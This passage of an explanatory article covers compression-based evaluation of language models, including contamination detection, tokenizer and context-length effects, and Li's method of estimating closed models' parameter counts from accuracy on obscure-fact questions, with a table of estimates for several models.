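The probabilities of correct and incorrect options tended to rise together as models grew, presumably because larger models are better at predicting anything that looks like an answer. But for a given probability of the correct option, the probability of the incorrect ones could vary by several orders of magnitude.

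This is compatible with the strong correlations that Huang and colleagues found, which concern average scores among models already well above chance. A model's average score can be predictable even when we can't predict which questions it will get right. Schaeffer and colleagues add that shifts among the wrong options may not cancel out in the average, because a shift matters only when a wrong option comes close to overtaking the correct one.

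### Contamination, tokenizers and context length

Benchmark questions often end up in training data, which raises accuracy without improving the ability the test is meant to measure. To detect this, Huang and colleagues took the 20% of tokens in each question to which a model assigned the lowest probability, and averaged their code lengths. An unusually low average suggests that the question was in the model's training data. Alibaba's Qwen models had unusually low averages on two math benchmarks and also scored higher than their compression predicted, so Huang and colleagues left them out when fitting the line for mathematics.

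Text used to measure compression can leak into training data too. Using new text reduces the risk, but Tan and colleagues warn that training cutoffs may be unclear and that older copies of a text may exist. Their samples from July 2026 will also become less useful as developers train new models on them.

New texts differ greatly in how predictable they are, so a low code length does not prove leakage, and models can be compared only on the same text. *Llamazip* (2025), which describes a compressor built on Meta's Llama, reports an average of 2.07 bits per character on three documents newer than Llama 3. An earlier compressor of the same type compressed a text that its model had probably not seen either to only 0.84 bits per character.

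The tokenizer still affects bits per byte, and the direction of the effect can depend on the size of the model. In tests by Delétang and colleagues, moving from single characters to a vocabulary of 20,000 tokens improved compression from 22.9% to 19.3% for a model with 200,000 parameters but worsened it from 6.4% to 9.0% for one with 38 million. In Tan and colleagues' data, the number of bytes per token had little correlation with compression in most categories after controlling for model size. The exception was encyclopedia articles in other languages, where the correlation was −0.53. Developers who adapt a tokenizer to many languages probably also train on more text in those languages, so the tokenizer may not be the cause.

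The amount of preceding text also matters, because each sentence makes the next easier to predict. Huang and colleagues gave every model the same window of 1,900 tokens, which was long enough for all their benchmarks. The order of the models can change with longer documents, so a ranking based on short passages doesn't show which model makes better use of a long one. Tan and colleagues compared Qwen3 8B with a version of RWKV7, a recurrent model that condenses earlier text into a memory of fixed size. RWKV7 was 0.07 percentage points ahead in the second kilobyte of scientific papers, but 0.37 points behind between the 16th and 32nd kilobytes.

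### Post-trained and closed models

Both of these large comparisons used only base models. Huang and colleagues explain that post-trained models no longer predict arbitrary text, because their later training focuses on replying to users. A chatbot may assign a lower probability to the next sentence of a novel than its base model did and still answer every question about the plot, so a longer code after post-training does not show that the model has lost knowledge.

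Closed models are missing because experimenters can't get the probabilities they need. So for many of the most popular models, the only widely available evidence is the text they produce.

### Estimating a model's size from obscure facts

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) uses such written answers to estimate how much closed models have stored, and from that how many parameters they have. Li starts from the fact that a parameter can hold only a few bits. A model can work out the answer to a math problem, but not the year an obscure journal first appeared. Li estimates that a founding year contains about 9 bits of information, since there are roughly 500 plausible years.

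The test has 1,400 questions in seven levels of obscurity. Many ask for founding years, and 345 ask for a computer scientist's field and one paper, system, employer or co-author. Li later removed 89 questions with ambiguous names or other defects. A model's accuracy A is the average over the seven levels, with no penalty for wrong answers. Li then fitted a line to 93 open models whose size N, in billions of parameters, is public:

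A = 0.159 × log10(N) + constant

Each tenfold increase in size adds about 16 percentage points. To estimate a closed model's size, one measures its accuracy and solves for N. The line accounts for 91% of the variation in accuracy among the open models. When Li left each of them out in turn and estimated its size from the others, the typical estimate was off by a factor of 1.48, and 72% were within a factor of 2. The 90% prediction interval extends by a factor of about 3.2 in either direction, which gives very wide ranges for closed models:

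| Model | Accuracy | Estimated parameters | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82.6% | 4.7 trillion | 1.5 to 15.1 trillion |
| Claude Fable 5 | 80.5% | 3.5 trillion | 1.1 to 11.2 trillion |
| Grok-4 | 76.6% | 2.0 trillion | 0.6 to 6.3 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 236 billion | 74 to 753 billion |

Estimates above a trillion parameters are less certain than the intervals suggest, because only two of the open models used for the fit are that large.

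The limit on bits per parameter constrains the estimate less than it seems to. At 9 bits each, the remaining questions together hold about 12,000 bits, which several thousand parameters could store. The estimate depends on the fitted line, and so on the assumption that closed models learned obscure facts from similar data and at a similar rate to open ones. A developer could make a small model appear much larger than it is by training it on the published questions.

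The way Li chose the questions also favors a good fit. He sorted them into levels using six models of increasing size and dropped any that a smaller model got right and a larger one got wrong. Accuracy on the remaining questions was therefore bound to rise with size among those six models, but not necessarily among the many others in the fit.

On ordinary benchmarks, newer models match much larger old ones, and by one estimate, ability per parameter doubles about every 3.5 months. But on Li's questions, models of a given size showed no significant improvement over time. This difference supports the idea that the test measures storage. Better training seems to have made small models more capable without letting them hold many more obscure facts.

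Accuracy still depends on how often a model declines to answer. The estimated size of Claude Opus, run without reasoning, falls from about 1.3 trillion parameters for version 4.6 to 236 billion for version 4.8. Li attributes the drop to more frequent refusals and treats the estimates for models that refuse often as lower bounds. An error of 8 percentage points in accuracy changes an estimate by a factor of 3.2, so a modest change in how often a model answers "I don't know" has a large effect.

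Reasoning before answering can have an even larger effect. Across 30 pairs of models with and without reasoning, it raised accuracy by an average of only 2.3 points, but it raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy by 17.3 points. On the fitted line, that gain is equivalent to making the model 12 times larger. A model can't work out when a museum opened by reasoning alone, so apart from better guesses, the additional correct answers must have come from facts the model had stored but failed to give when it answered at once.
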